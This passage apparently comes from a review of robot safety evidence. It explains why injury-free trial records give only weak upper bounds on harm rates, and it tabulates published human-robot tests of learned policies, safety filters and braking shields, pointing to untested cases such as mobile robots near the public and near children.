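### How little a clean record proves

Suppose one of these robots runs many times and hurts nobody. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is given by

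$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 harmless trials, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 10%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. These figures are 95% upper bounds. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from the record alone. One injury in the 500 trials would raise the bound to about 0.95%.

The same rule applies to hours, so showing a rate below one injury per million hours takes the three million hours mentioned earlier. Even if nobody had been hurt in Agility's 65,000 hours with Digit, the rate could still be as high as one injury in about 22,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand robots working eight hours a day would injure someone about 135 times a year.

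The trials also have to be independent, and they rarely are when the same people take part repeatedly. In handover tests by Mulkana and colleagues, none of 360 grasps pressed on the volunteer's palm with more than 10 newtons. If each grasp counts as a separate trial, this result puts the rate of harder grasps below 0.8%. But only twelve people took part, so if the danger depends on how a particular person moves, there were really twelve trials, and up to a quarter of people could be at risk.

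The same calculation applies to robot shows. After 100 shows without an injury, the injury rate could still be as high as 3% per show. This assumes that the next audience will behave like the previous ones, but a child might climb over the cordon for the first time.

### Which combinations nobody has tested

The table lists the main tests discussed so far. "None" means that people near the robot were not part of the test.

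| Test | Robot | People | What set the motion | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzog and colleagues, waste sorting | Real, mobile with arm | Office workers | Learned policy | Objects sorted correctly |
| Trautman and colleagues, cafeteria | Real, mobile | Ordinary diners | Programmed planner | Safety and efficiency in crowds |
| Han and colleagues, *DR-MPC* | Real, mobile | Up to four, used to the robot | Policy trained on site | Entries into buffer zones |
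| Nagahisa and colleagues, uncooperative pedestrians | Real, mobile | Two | Learned policy | Collisions |
| Jafari and colleagues, comfort | Real, mobile | Pedestrians | Programmed forces or remote control | Reported comfort |
| Hao, pillars | Simulated, fixed arm | None | Learned policy | Collisions and clearance |
| Mestres and colleagues, chance constraints | Simulated and real humanoid and drone | None | Learned policy | Limit violations, in simulation |
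| Mulkana and colleagues, handovers | Real, fixed arm | Twelve volunteers | Learned policy with energy filter | Force on the palm |
| Liu and colleagues, cup delivery | Real, arm on a wheeled robot | One | Learned policy with reshaped actions | Contact and distance |
| Kim, twenty obstacles | Simulated, mobile | None | Learned policy, with and without filter | Collisions |
| Muraccioli and colleagues, joint limits | Real humanoid and fixed arm | None | Learned policy with filter | Joint and torque violations |
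| Thumm and Althoff, first shield | Simulated, fixed arm | Recorded movements | Learned policy with braking shield | Dangerous collisions |
| Thumm and colleagues, workbench | Real, fixed arm | One | Set motion with shield | Share of motion completed |
| Thumm and colleagues, contact | Real, fixed arm | None | Set motion with shield | Peak force and energy |
| Römer and colleagues, braking on the path | Real, fixed arm | One | Policy copied from people, with shield | Success and time in unsafe states |
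| Yang and colleagues, *CBF-RL* | Simulated, mobile | None | Learned policy, with and without filter | Success rate |
| Park and colleagues, *DODGER* | Real humanoid | Five pedestrians | Learned policy, no filter | Contact and barrier value |
| Brunke and colleagues, semantic rules | Real, fixed arm | None | Remote control with filter | Broken rules about objects |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, *CORE* | Real, four-legged | People in a laboratory | Programmed controller with filter | Entry into unsafe areas |
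| *CarryOn* | Simulated, fixed arm | None | Learned policy, with and without shield | Safety violations |

No mobile robot in the table had a verified stop when it was used around real people. The tests with a braking shield all used fixed arms, while the mobile robots used around real people relied on filters without a verified fallback, on an operator, or on the policy itself. The table also gives no contact forces for mobile robots.

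Few of the tests involved people who just happened to be there. The cafeteria robot's planner was programmed rather than learned. The policy used in the offices was learned, but the main result there was about rubbish. Neither row shows how often a robot using a learned policy touches members of the public.

None of the tests focuses on children, who were hurt in most of the public incidents described here. Researchers can't ethically test a kicking humanoid near a five-year-old, but they could use a child-sized dummy that runs in, climbs over a cordon or stands still in front of the robot. They could measure how often the robot detects the dummy, how long it takes to stop, and where it falls.
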